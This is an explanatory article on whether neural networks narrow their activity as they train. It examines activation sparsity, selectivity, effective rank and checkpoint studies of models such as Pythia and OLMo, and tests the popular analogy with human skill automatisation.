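# How Neural Networks Specialise During Training, and How This Compares With Human Expertise

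## What does it mean to say that learning narrows, and how can it be measured?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values from examples. The values start out random, so the network's outputs are useless at first. By the end of training, the network may recognise photographs or continue a paragraph of English. In a popular account of how this happens, called the broad-to-narrow pattern, most of the network takes part in everything early in training, and by the end a small set of specialised units performs the task. Proponents often add that human skill develops the same way, because a practised task takes less effort than a new one.

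"Narrowing" can refer to at least six quantities that researchers measure in networks. Some of these can fall while others rise, so whether the account is right depends on which one we mean.

### The parts of a network

The adjustable values are the network's weights. To train them, a programmer first chooses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In pretraining, the long first phase of a language model's training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is high when the token that actually came next had a low probability. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers it:

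$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The usual loss contains no term for specialisation, so any units that specialise do so as a side effect of lowering the error.

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total, $z$, through an activation function to produce its activation. The ReLU function outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, so it is always clear whether a neuron is active. The SiLU function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, has a similar shape but gives small negative outputs when $z$ is negative, and its output is exactly zero only when $z$ is zero. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold before counting the active neurons in a SiLU network.

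Most current language models are transformers, a design that alternates two kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers hold the neurons and process each token separately. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, write the output of the common "gated" version as a sum over neurons, where neuron $i$ contributes

$$n_i = \mathbf{w}^{out}_i \, \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{gate}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}) \, (\mathbf{w}^{in}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

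In this expression, $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $\sigma$ is the activation function and the three $\mathbf{w}$'s are the neuron's weights. Because the layer adds the neurons' contributions, a neuron whose $n_i$ is close to zero could be removed with little effect on the layer's output for that input. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

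A feature is a direction in the network's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as "this text is French". A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that one neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" comes up again later, the two heads together find what followed it last time and raise the probability of "Potter".

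Researchers find out what a component does by intervening on it. In ablation, they switch it off or replace its output with an average, and see which behaviour suffers. Patching is a less disruptive variant that replaces the component's activation with one from another input. In Kendiukhov's example, a model completes sentences about where famous buildings stand. The researcher stores one component's activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, inserts it while the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum, and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Methods that only read activations can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

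### Open checkpoints

A finished model contains no record of how it changed during training. Studying those changes requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training, and until recently few were public. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the families of language models in common use and counted one checkpoint per model for GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo.

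Their own suite has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The team trained each size twice, once on a large collection of English text and once on a version without near-duplicates. Within each version, all sizes saw the same text in the same order, so differences between a small and a large model do not come from the data. The team saved checkpoints at step 0, before any learning, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps up to 143,000. Each step covers about two million tokens, so checkpoints saved only every thousand steps would miss the changes during the first two billion tokens.

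A single run can still mislead, since the random starting weights and the order of the data both affect the result. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of the models at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million weights, which added about 7,000 checkpoints. Training mostly went very similarly across copies, but two of the ten 410-million-weight runs were outliers with sudden spikes in the loss. At the end of training, different copies' answers to individual multiple-choice questions also agreed only moderately. A curve from one run is therefore decent evidence about the general shape of learning, but less reliable on the details.

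Pythia's models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is few by present standards. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) released hundreds of checkpoints of models with 1 and 7 billion weights, trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, along with the means to reconstruct every batch of data. These models use a gated activation function of the SiLU family instead of ReLU, so their activity can't be measured by counting zeros. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published all intermediate checkpoints at 7 and 32 billion weights, including those from the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, using 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights. Engineers chose this low activity, so it is not evidence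 about what learning does.

A series of checkpoints may start too late to answer some questions. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), for example, uses ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, the earliest taken after a billion tokens. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), which covers models trained with an added penalty on activations, the level of activity had already settled by about that point. The Pythia checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) start earlier, at step 0, and include ten more before step 1,000.

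### The pattern as its proponents put it

*Sparse Neural Networks as a Computational Analogue of Controlled-to-Automatic Processing*, an essay from May 2026, describes the pattern and its parallel with human skill in full. Psychologists distinguish controlled processing, which is slow, effortful and flexible, from automatic processing, which is fast, needs little attention and is hard to change. Practice turns the first into the second. The essay compares a dense, randomly initialised network to the controlled stage, a trained network to an intermediate stage of consolidation, and a "pruned" network, with most of its connections deleted, to automatic skill. On this view, the brain becomes expert "by becoming sparser in its activation patterns" (a later section covers the brain-imaging evidence), and it becomes less flexible as it becomes more efficient. The essay applies the analogy only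 to the outcome of learning, not the mechanism, since brains do not learn by the same algorithm.

The argument relies on the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the surviving weights to their original random values and trained again. The reduced network, often 10 to 20% of the original size, performed as well as the full one. This surprising result shows that a smaller network would have been enough, but since an engineer removes the weights after training, it does not show that activity in the full network narrowed while it learned.

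Luo and colleagues point out that pruning removes the same weights for every input, whereas a sparsely active network keeps all its weights and uses different neurons for different inputs. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports deleting 95% of the weights from small networks with 12 to 24 hidden neurons and finding no neuron that output zero on every validation example, either before or after pruning. These networks were tiny and trained on easy two-way classifications, so the result may not apply to language models, but it shows that we can't infer that a network relies on few neurons just because most of its connections are dispensable. The essay is best read as a clear statement of the hypothesis. Testing it requires measuring activations and what happens when components are missing.

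### Four neurons, two outcomes

Suppose a layer has four neurons and receives four different inputs. At the start of training, every neuron has an activation of 1 for every input. Two things could happen next.

- **Outcome A.** Neuron 1 fires only for input 1, neuron 2 only for input 2, and so on.
- **Outcome B.** Neuron 1 fires for all four inputs, and the other three never fire.

Activity per input has dropped from 100% to 25% in both outcomes, so that number alone can't distinguish them. In outcome A every neuron has become a specialist, whereas in outcome B the only working neuron responds the same way to every input, so the layer is no more useful for telling the inputs apart than it was at the start.

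Neuroscientists have a formula, due to Vinje and Gallant, that makes the difference visible. For a list of $n$ activations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ it is

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \left(\sum r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

$S$ is 0 when all the activations are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies it to an artificial network in two ways. Population sparseness is $S$ calculated from all neurons' activations for one input. Lifetime sparseness, a measure of selectivity, is $S$ calculated from one neuron's activations for all inputs. Population sparseness is 1 in both outcomes. Lifetime sparseness is 1 for every neuron in outcome A. In outcome B, it is 0 for the neuron that fires and undefined for the three silent neurons, because the formula divides zero by zero.

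The table extends the comparison to all six quantities, on the assumption that the next layer adds up the four activations.

| Quantity | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons active per input | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Neurons ever used over all inputs | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Selectivity of the neurons that fire | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Directions the activations use | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Neurons that the response to one input depends on | 4 | 1 | 1 |
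| Division of labour | none | complete | none |

The same problem arises in real nervous systems. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* warns that population and lifetime sparseness can be poorly correlated. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded neurons in awake rats and found that a sound typically drove fewer than 5% of them to a high firing rate at any instant. This figure is consistent with a population of narrow specialists but does not establish one. Half of the neurons they tested responded to none of the sounds, and in spontaneous activity about 16% of the neurons produced half of all the spikes. The unresponsive half may have been tuned to sounds that were not played, or may have had no part in hearing the sounds that were played.

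### Six quantities and their pitfalls

**Neurons active per input.** The activation ratio is the share of neurons that contribute noticeably for one input, and activation sparsity is one minus that share. To decide which neurons count as active, Luo and colleagues leave out those with the smallest contributions $n_i$, raising the cut-off until the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, has gone up by 1%. The remaining neurons are active. In one ReLU model with 0.8 billion weights, this method gave an activation ratio 61% lower than counting non-zero activations did. Researchers therefore cannot pool numbers from studies that use different cut-offs, though they can still follow a trend across the checkpoints within each study.

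**Neurons ever used over a dataset.** A neuron that never fires for any input is called "dead". In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the OPT models, which use ReLU, and found that over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never fired. The layers with many such neurons were all in the first half of the network. The researchers acknowledge that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Other papers use "dead" differently. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* applies it to a neuron that stays at zero for one training step of about a million tokens. *Aurora* (2026) applies it to neurons that receive almost no updates during training, and adds that in a finished model these are hard to tell from neurons that have settled on a stable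 feature. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports very few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and tentatively attributes this to their activation function, SiLU.

**Selectivity of a unit.** For image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) introduced a simple index. Take a unit's average activation for the class of images that excites it most, $\mu_{max}$, and its average over all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$. The index is

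$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

and runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (one class only). It misses units that carry a little information about every class. It is also silent on whether selectivity does any good, and here the evidence is awkward for the pattern. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), ablating class-selective neurons damages accuracy more in the early epochs of training than in later ones, where the pattern would lead one to expect growing dependence on specialists. Ablation has a blind spot of its own, which *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) identifies: it can show that a trained network relies on selective units, but not that the network had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos tested this second question by adding a term to the loss that encourages or discourages selectivity, and concluded that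 selectivity is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

**Dimensions used by the representation.** Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a layer's activations use, regardless of which neurons carry the activity. In a layer of a thousand neurons, every neuron could fire for every input while the activations used only two directions. In the four-neuron example, specialisation raised the number of directions from one to four because the layer needed more directions to separate its inputs.

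**The number of units a task depends on** is a causal quantity defined for a particular task, not for the network as a whole. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies the set of neurons that accounts for a given share of the causal effect on a grammatical task at each checkpoint, and repeats the count at several thresholds. If the set shrinks, the effect has become concentrated in fewer neurons, but the rest of the network may still be active in other tasks.

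**Division of labour between components.** Components divide labour when different neurons, heads or layers do different jobs. Voita and colleagues found ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest trained OPT model that respond to a token's position in the text. Each responds to its own ranges of positions, and all ten are needed to cover every position. Showing division of labour requires comparing components with each other, because ten neurons could all score high on selectivity while doing the same job.

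The next table sets out what would count as evidence either way, comparing early checkpoints with late ones.

| Quantity | Fits the pattern | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons active per input | The activation ratio falls | It stays level or rises |
| Neurons ever used | More neurons fall silent for good | All stay in use, or silent ones become active |
| Selectivity | Units respond to fewer kinds of input, and the network relies on them more | Units broaden, or the network does equally well without selective units |
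| Dimensions used | Effective rank falls | Effective rank rises |
| Units a task depends on | A smaller set carries the same share of the effect, with performance at least as good | The set grows or keeps its size |
| Division of labour | Components with overlapping jobs come to do different ones | Jobs stay shared, or become more so |

Neither outcome in the four-neuron example passes all six tests. Outcome A fails on total use and dimensions, and outcome B fails on selectivity, dimensions and division of labour. A proponent could reasonably reply that they meant outcome A all along. Their claim would then be that each input comes to use a small set of units, which needs different evidence from the claim that the network ends up with a small set of units.

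The starting point also matters. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, simulated a model of the visual cortex twice, with the same learning rules but different initial settings. Activity became less sparse during learning when the neurons began with high firing thresholds and strong mutual inhibition, and more sparse when both started lower. Both runs ended with similar sparseness and similar responses to images. A rise or fall in activity can therefore reflect the random initial state as much as anything the network learned, which is a good reason to report the activity level at step 0 and at the end, along with the direction of change.

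## Do fewer neurons fire as training goes on?

In networks that use ReLU, the share of neurons active for each input (the activation ratio) usually falls steeply early in training. In gated SiLU networks, which most current language models use, the best available measurements show a modest rise. The share can also rise in some layers of a network while falling in others. Most of these measurements track the activation ratio, but some count the neurons that a network uses at all.

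### From half active to a few per cent

Random weights make a neuron's total $z$ positive about as often as negative, so roughly half the neurons in a ReLU network are active at step 0. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) tracked this share in T5-Base, a transformer that learns to fill gaps in text. The share fell early in training and then stayed fairly stable. By the end, an average of 2.7% of neurons were active per token, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest.

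Li and colleagues also checked whether only a small group of neurons ever fired. In the first layer of a trained T5, every neuron fired at least occasionally over 409,600 tokens, and about 93.5% of them fired for fewer than one token in ten. Different tokens therefore activated different neurons, as in outcome A of the four-neuron example, although we can't tell from these counts what each neuron responded to.

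The same fall appears in recent models that use squared ReLU, which outputs $z^2$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 162 million weights and measured the share of these zeros every 300 steps. It rose rapidly from about 50% to 82%. In Nemotron-H, a finished model with 8 billion weights, they found a share of 92.73%.

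An older measurement shows that activity can fall and then partly recover. In *Compressing DMA Engine*, Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) wanted to save memory by compressing the zeros that inactive neurons output, so they measured the share of active neurons in the image classifier AlexNet every 2,000 iterations over a training run of 226,000. This share dropped sharply while the loss was falling fastest, rose gradually as accuracy improved, and then levelled off. But in the first convolutional layer, which detects simple patterns such as edges, it stayed within two percentage points of 50% throughout.

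Rhu and colleagues suggest that AlexNet first learned which features of an image to ignore, then recovered useful features it had neglected. They also point to the learning rate (the step size), which they lowered during training. Either could explain why the number of neurons firing rose again after its early fall. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown this rise.

### The Sparsing Law

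Since counting zeros doesn't work for SiLU, Luo and colleagues needed a definition of "active" that suits both SiLU and ReLU. Their measure, CETT (cumulative errors of tail truncation), is the relative error in a layer's output when its weakest neurons are left out:

$$\text{CETT} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in W} n_i \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{i} n_i \right\rVert}, \qquad W = \{\, i : \lVert n_i \rVert < \epsilon \,\}$$

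Here $n_i$ is neuron $i$'s contribution to the output, $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector, and $W$ is the set of neurons whose contributions are shorter than the threshold $\epsilon$. Each layer has its own threshold, chosen so that all layers have the same CETT, and the permitted 1% rise in perplexity determines that value.

Luo and colleagues trained ReLU and SiLU models at five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, and measured the activation ratio as the amount of training data, $D$, increased. The ReLU models followed a falling curve:

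$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D) = \exp(-cD^{\alpha} + b) + A_0$$

and the SiLU models a rising one:

$$A_{\text{SiLU}}(D) = -\frac{c}{D^{\alpha}} + A_0$$

In both formulas, $A_0$ is the level that the ratio approaches with unlimited data, and $b$, $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each model, with $c$ and $\alpha$ positive. The constants for the 0.8-billion-weight models give these values:

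| Training data | ReLU: neurons active | SiLU: neurons active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 10.0% | 32.6% |
| 100 billion tokens | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| Limit | 7.2% | 38.3% |

Model size made little difference to the limits, which ranged from 6.1% to 7.8% of neurons active for ReLU and from 38.2% to 40.9% for SiLU. A larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion weights and nearly 800 billion training tokens, also fitted the falling curve, with a limit of 6.48%. According to the fitted curve, the model was within a tenth of a percentage point of that limit by the end of training.

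The two kinds of model also performed about equally well. At 1.2 billion weights, the ReLU model averaged 60.0% on commonsense reasoning tests and 53.2% on reading comprehension, compared with 59.6% and 54.8% for the SiLU model. Because the models learned the same material about equally well while their activity moved in opposite directions, this is strong evidence that the broad-to-narrow pattern is not general and that learning does not require activity to fall.

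The curves leave out the beginning of training, though, because Luo and colleagues excluded the warm-up period, when the learning rate is still climbing and activity fluctuates a lot. For the 0.8-billion-weight model, the SiLU formula gives a negative ratio below about 1.5 billion tokens, so it can't describe the first steps. SiLU activity may have fallen before the rise began. The ReLU table likewise shows only the last few percentage points of the decline, after most of the fall from 50% would already have happened.

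The researchers set the CETT value using the last five checkpoints and applied it to the whole run. The 1% limit on extra perplexity therefore applies only to the end of training, and the same CETT might raise perplexity by more or less at an early checkpoint. The trend shows how many neurons are needed to reproduce a layer's output equally closely, which may differ from how many are needed for equally good predictions.

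Luo and colleagues also found that the activation ratio took much longer to settle than the loss. They interpret this as neurons continuing to specialise after the loss has almost stopped improving, and suggest monitoring the ratio to see when specialisation is complete. The delay shows that the network is still changing internally, but it is less clear that the change is specialisation. A layer of specialists can have the same activation ratio as a layer in which one neuron does most of the firing, and in SiLU models the ratio slowly rises.

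### Current gated models and mixtures of experts

SiLU matters because it is common. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, the gated layer built on SiLU, as still the most widely adopted gated design, and names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Most measurements of these models were taken at the end of training. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the largest share of activations they could set to zero in finished Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 models while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy. This share, which they call critical sparsity, was substantial in every family and tended to be higher in larger models, but it varied considerably between tasks.

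The closest they come to a before-and-after measurement is a comparison of pretrained Gemma 3 models with versions trained further to follow instructions. At the larger sizes, the instruction-tuned versions tolerated more of their activations being set to zero. This is consistent with models needing less activity as training goes on, at least in this later stage. It doesn't contradict the rise in Luo and colleagues' SiLU models, which had only been pretrained.

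Gated models can also be trained to use far fewer neurons. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) reports doing this to Qwen-3.5-4B with 10 billion additional tokens. The model stayed within 1.0 percentage point of the original's accuracy at 75% sparsity and within 1.9 points at 85%. Swapping the activation function can be less successful. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), fine-tuning a SiLU model with ReLU produced about 80% sparsity, but the model was not competitive. So a gated model can perform well with most of its neurons inactive, but ordinary training does not specifically encourage this.

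Mixture-of-experts models have some sparsity by design. Their feed-forward layers are made up of separate networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a small, fixed number of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, each token goes to 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. Szatkowski and colleagues found that about the same share of neurons could be switched off inside each expert as in an ordinary model, so the two kinds of sparsity can coexist.

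During training, the router can change where it sends tokens. *Chain-of-Experts* (2025) reports that routes became more concentrated in a model trained on general text, but more diffuse in one trained on mathematics problems. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that routing in a bilingual model quickly came to depend on the token's category. After the eighth pass through the data, this dependence weakened and tokens spread more evenly over the experts. Neither result suggests that routing generally narrows.

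The amount of specialisation can also stay steady while which neurons are specialised changes. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified the neurons that mattered most for different domains of text in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. At the earliest public checkpoint, after 20 billion training tokens, the sets of neurons overlapped by 70.5% within a domain and by 20.8% across domains. The gap between these figures stayed close to 50 percentage points for the rest of training, but the correlation between the neurons' importance rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.337.

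### Layers that move in opposite directions

An average over the whole network can also hide differences between layers. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They measured the share of neurons that fired for a single token (the activation ratio), at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The batch figure approximates the share of neurons the network uses at all.

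| Layer | Per token, end | Per sequence, end | Per batch, start | Per batch, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 4.1% | 12.2% | 97.0% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 93.2% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 90.9% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 89.0% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 88.2% | 86.1% |
| 6 (last) | 3.0% | 58.0% | 87.5% | 95.6% |

By the end of training, every layer used only a few per cent of its neurons for any one token. Over a batch, 83.8% of the first layer's neurons had switched off and almost none had switched on. In the last layer, 3.8% had switched off and 12.2% had switched on, so more of its neurons were active across the batch than in a random network.

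The first layer's remaining neurons also fired much more often than the last layer's. Among neurons that fired at all in a sequence, the median one fired for 13.5% of the tokens in the first layer and 0.6% in the last. The first layer had moved partway towards outcome B in the four-neuron example, with a small group of neurons responding to many different inputs, while the last layer looked more like outcome A. Wild and Anderson suggest that the first layer represents tokens by how strongly each neuron in a shared set fires, and the last layer by which neurons fire. They didn't test this by identifying what the neurons respond to.

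Wild and Anderson's result agrees with what Voita and colleagues found in OPT, where the layers with many silent neurons all came early. It doesn't match T5, where Li and colleagues found no permanently silent neurons even in the first layer. Width might explain the difference, because Wild and Anderson's six-layer model had more than ten times as many neurons per layer as T5-Base, and narrower versions of it used a larger fraction of their neurons. The smaller sample of text can't explain it, because 99% of the T5 neurons fired for more than one token in a hundred and would almost certainly have fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

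### A by-product of optimisation?

Activity may fall because the network has found the few neurons each input needs, or as a by-product of gradient descent that would happen whatever the network was learning. Li and colleagues have the best evidence for the second explanation. They trained image transformers on photographs with random labels, and on images of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active by the end of training.

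A network can still memorise random labels, so a further experiment used an endless supply of random images with random labels and never showed the same pair twice. This left the network with nothing to memorise and no pattern to find. More neurons than usual stayed active in the middle layers, nearly 10% to 20%, but this was still far below the 50% at the start. Activity therefore falls even without real data, although the data affects how far it falls.

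Li and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the first step of training. For the squared-error loss $L = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{f} - \mathbf{y} \rVert^2$, suppose that the network's output is $\mathbf{f} = \sum_j \mathbf{v}_j \, \text{ReLU}(z_j)$, where $\mathbf{v}_j$ holds the output weights of neuron $j$ and $\mathbf{y}$ is the correct answer. If neuron $i$ is active, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{v}_i \cdot (\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{y})$$

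The output weights start out random, with an average of zero and no relation to each other or to $\mathbf{y}$. On average, everything in this product cancels except the neuron's own contribution, which leaves $z_i$ times the average of $\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert^2$. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers $z_i$. An active neuron with random output weights adds noise to the answer, and lowering its activation reduces the error. The theorem covers only the first step, because after that the output weights depend on the data, but it predicts an early fall in activation for any task.

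Wild and Anderson argue that neurons in their model did not switch off for the usual reason, which is that an unusual batch produces a large update and accidentally pushes a neuron permanently below zero. Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did soon afterwards. The peak learning rate still had a large effect. The first layer used 37.4% of its neurons per batch with a peak of 0.001, but only 13.3% with a peak of 0.003. This suggests that the final number of neurons in use does not depend only on what the task requires.

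They then tested whether disabling the silent neurons would reduce accuracy. At step 50,000 of a million, they took every neuron that had not fired in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and fixed its output at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy from then on was statistically indistinguishable from a normal run's. When they instead fixed the same share of randomly chosen neurons at zero, performance collapsed.

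Masking a silent neuron has no immediate effect. The result is informative because the network didn't need those neurons later either, even though most of its training was still ahead. The random mask shows that not just any 30% of neurons could be removed without harm. This is good evidence that the set of neurons the network would use was already settled. But the test would give the same result if gradient descent had switched the neurons off for reasons unrelated to the task and the network had then learned to work with the rest. It also can't show that switching them off improved anything, or that the surviving neurons were specialists.

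A second experiment casts doubt on the idea that the silent neurons were simply more than the task needed. Wild and Anderson trained a new model, giving each layer only as many neurons as the same layer had ended up using in an earlier run. If the silent neurons had been spare capacity, the smaller model should have used nearly all of its neurons, but its first layer used only 1,364 of 7,455 (18.2%), close to the 22.7% in the earlier run. The smaller model also performed substantially worse. Neurons that a network can do without after step 50,000 may still be useful at the start, perhaps because a larger random set is more likely to contain good starting points.

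Low activity can be useful even if it begins as a by-product. Li and colleagues modified an image transformer so that, for each input, only the 128 most active of the 3,072 neurons in each layer (about 4%) could pass on their output. The restricted model was almost as accurate as the normal one on ordinary images, at 74.83% compared with 74.85%. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, the restricted model reached 30.80% and the normal one 25.35%. The restricted model was also more accurate on noisy images.

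## Does the representation as a whole use fewer dimensions?

The representation uses fewer dimensions at some stages of training and more at others, and these changes can't be detected from the activation ratio. In the language models that researchers have tracked most closely, the number of dimensions in use drops at the very start of pretraining, then grows two- to threefold, then shrinks again. In at least one model, it later grew again.

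### Effective rank and spectral decay

To count the dimensions, a researcher runs many texts through a model and treats one layer's activations for each text as a point in space. Together the points form a cloud. Some directions through the cloud have a lot of variance, meaning that the points differ widely along them, and others have almost none. The covariance matrix of the activations gives the variance along each of its principal directions as an eigenvalue, $\lambda_i$. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives that direction's share of the variance, $p_i$. Effective rank, also known as RankMe, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

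$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is exactly $k$. If three directions have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is about 1.04 and the effective rank is about 2.83, slightly below three because the shares are uneven.

A second measure, the spectral decay exponent $\alpha$, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink from largest to smallest, assuming $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. The tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance when $\alpha = 1$, and a hundredth when $\alpha = 2$. A higher exponent therefore usually goes with a lower effective rank.

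Both measures depend only on relative variance, so a fall in effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that the layer uses fewer directions. Suppose 100 directions have equal variance, so the effective rank is 100. If one direction then grows until it has half of the total variance, while the other 99 keep the variance they had, the effective rank drops to about 20.

### Three phases of pretraining

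Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked both measures during the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. (This is not the Li team that counted active neurons in T5.) At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank did not.

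During the warm-up period, the effective rank collapsed. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B generated repetitive text that did not reflect the context. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold in what the researchers call the "entropy-seeking" phase, and fell in the "compression-seeking" phase as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The same sequence appeared in the intermediate layers, and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights.

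Late in OLMo-2 7B's training run of about 4 trillion tokens, the effective rank expanded again. Li and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining could bring further rounds of expansion and compression. Whether a model seems to have narrowed can therefore depend on when its developers stopped training it.

To see what the models were learning in each phase, the researchers also compared Pythia's predictions with those of an "∞-gram" model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, about 89% of these runs were five tokens or shorter, so the ∞-gram model is mostly a record of which tokens follow which short phrases. Pythia's agreement with the ∞-gram model increased during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or declined slightly.

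Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at around the time this agreement levelled off, so most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from memorising short phrases to using long-range context. The questions are short, so "long-range" here means longer than a handful of tokens. Alternatively, the model may have needed that much training to learn the facts. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both phases.

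Across checkpoints of the larger Pythia models, higher SciQ accuracy was associated with lower effective rank (correlations between -0.64 and -0.89). But almost anything that changes steadily over the later part of training will correlate with accuracy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mostly correlational.

### Does compression leave a small core?

If a model had come to rely on a few important directions, those directions should be enough to do the task. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting directions from the models' representations and measuring accuracy on SciQ:

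| Directions kept | Pythia-1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.838 | 0.970 |
| All except the top 10 | 0.849 | 0.966 |
| All except the top 50 | 0.835 | 0.970 |
| Only the top 50 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
| Only the top 10 | 0.225 | 0.155 |

SciQ questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. Pythia-1B did no better than that when restricted to the 10 directions with the most variance, and deleting those 10 directions made almost no difference to its score. The information that the models needed was spread over many directions with less variance.

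This is strong evidence that compression doesn't reduce a representation to a small core. But the table has no figures for early checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models needed more or fewer directions earlier in training.

### Why the rank might rise and then fall

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model. It computes features as a linear function of the input and learns to classify them by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining. Two properties it shares with language models mattered. Some classes are much more common than others, as some words are, and the features have fewer dimensions than there are classes, as a language model's representations have fewer dimensions than there are tokens in its vocabulary.

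The simple model first separates the most common classes. Its representation then expands as its predictions for those classes become more confident. When it gets to the rare classes, it has no unused dimensions left, so it has to reuse existing directions. More of the new information goes into the dominant direction, which lowers the effective rank. The compression phase disappeared when the researchers made all classes equally common, provided enough dimensions, or replaced cross-entropy with squared error.

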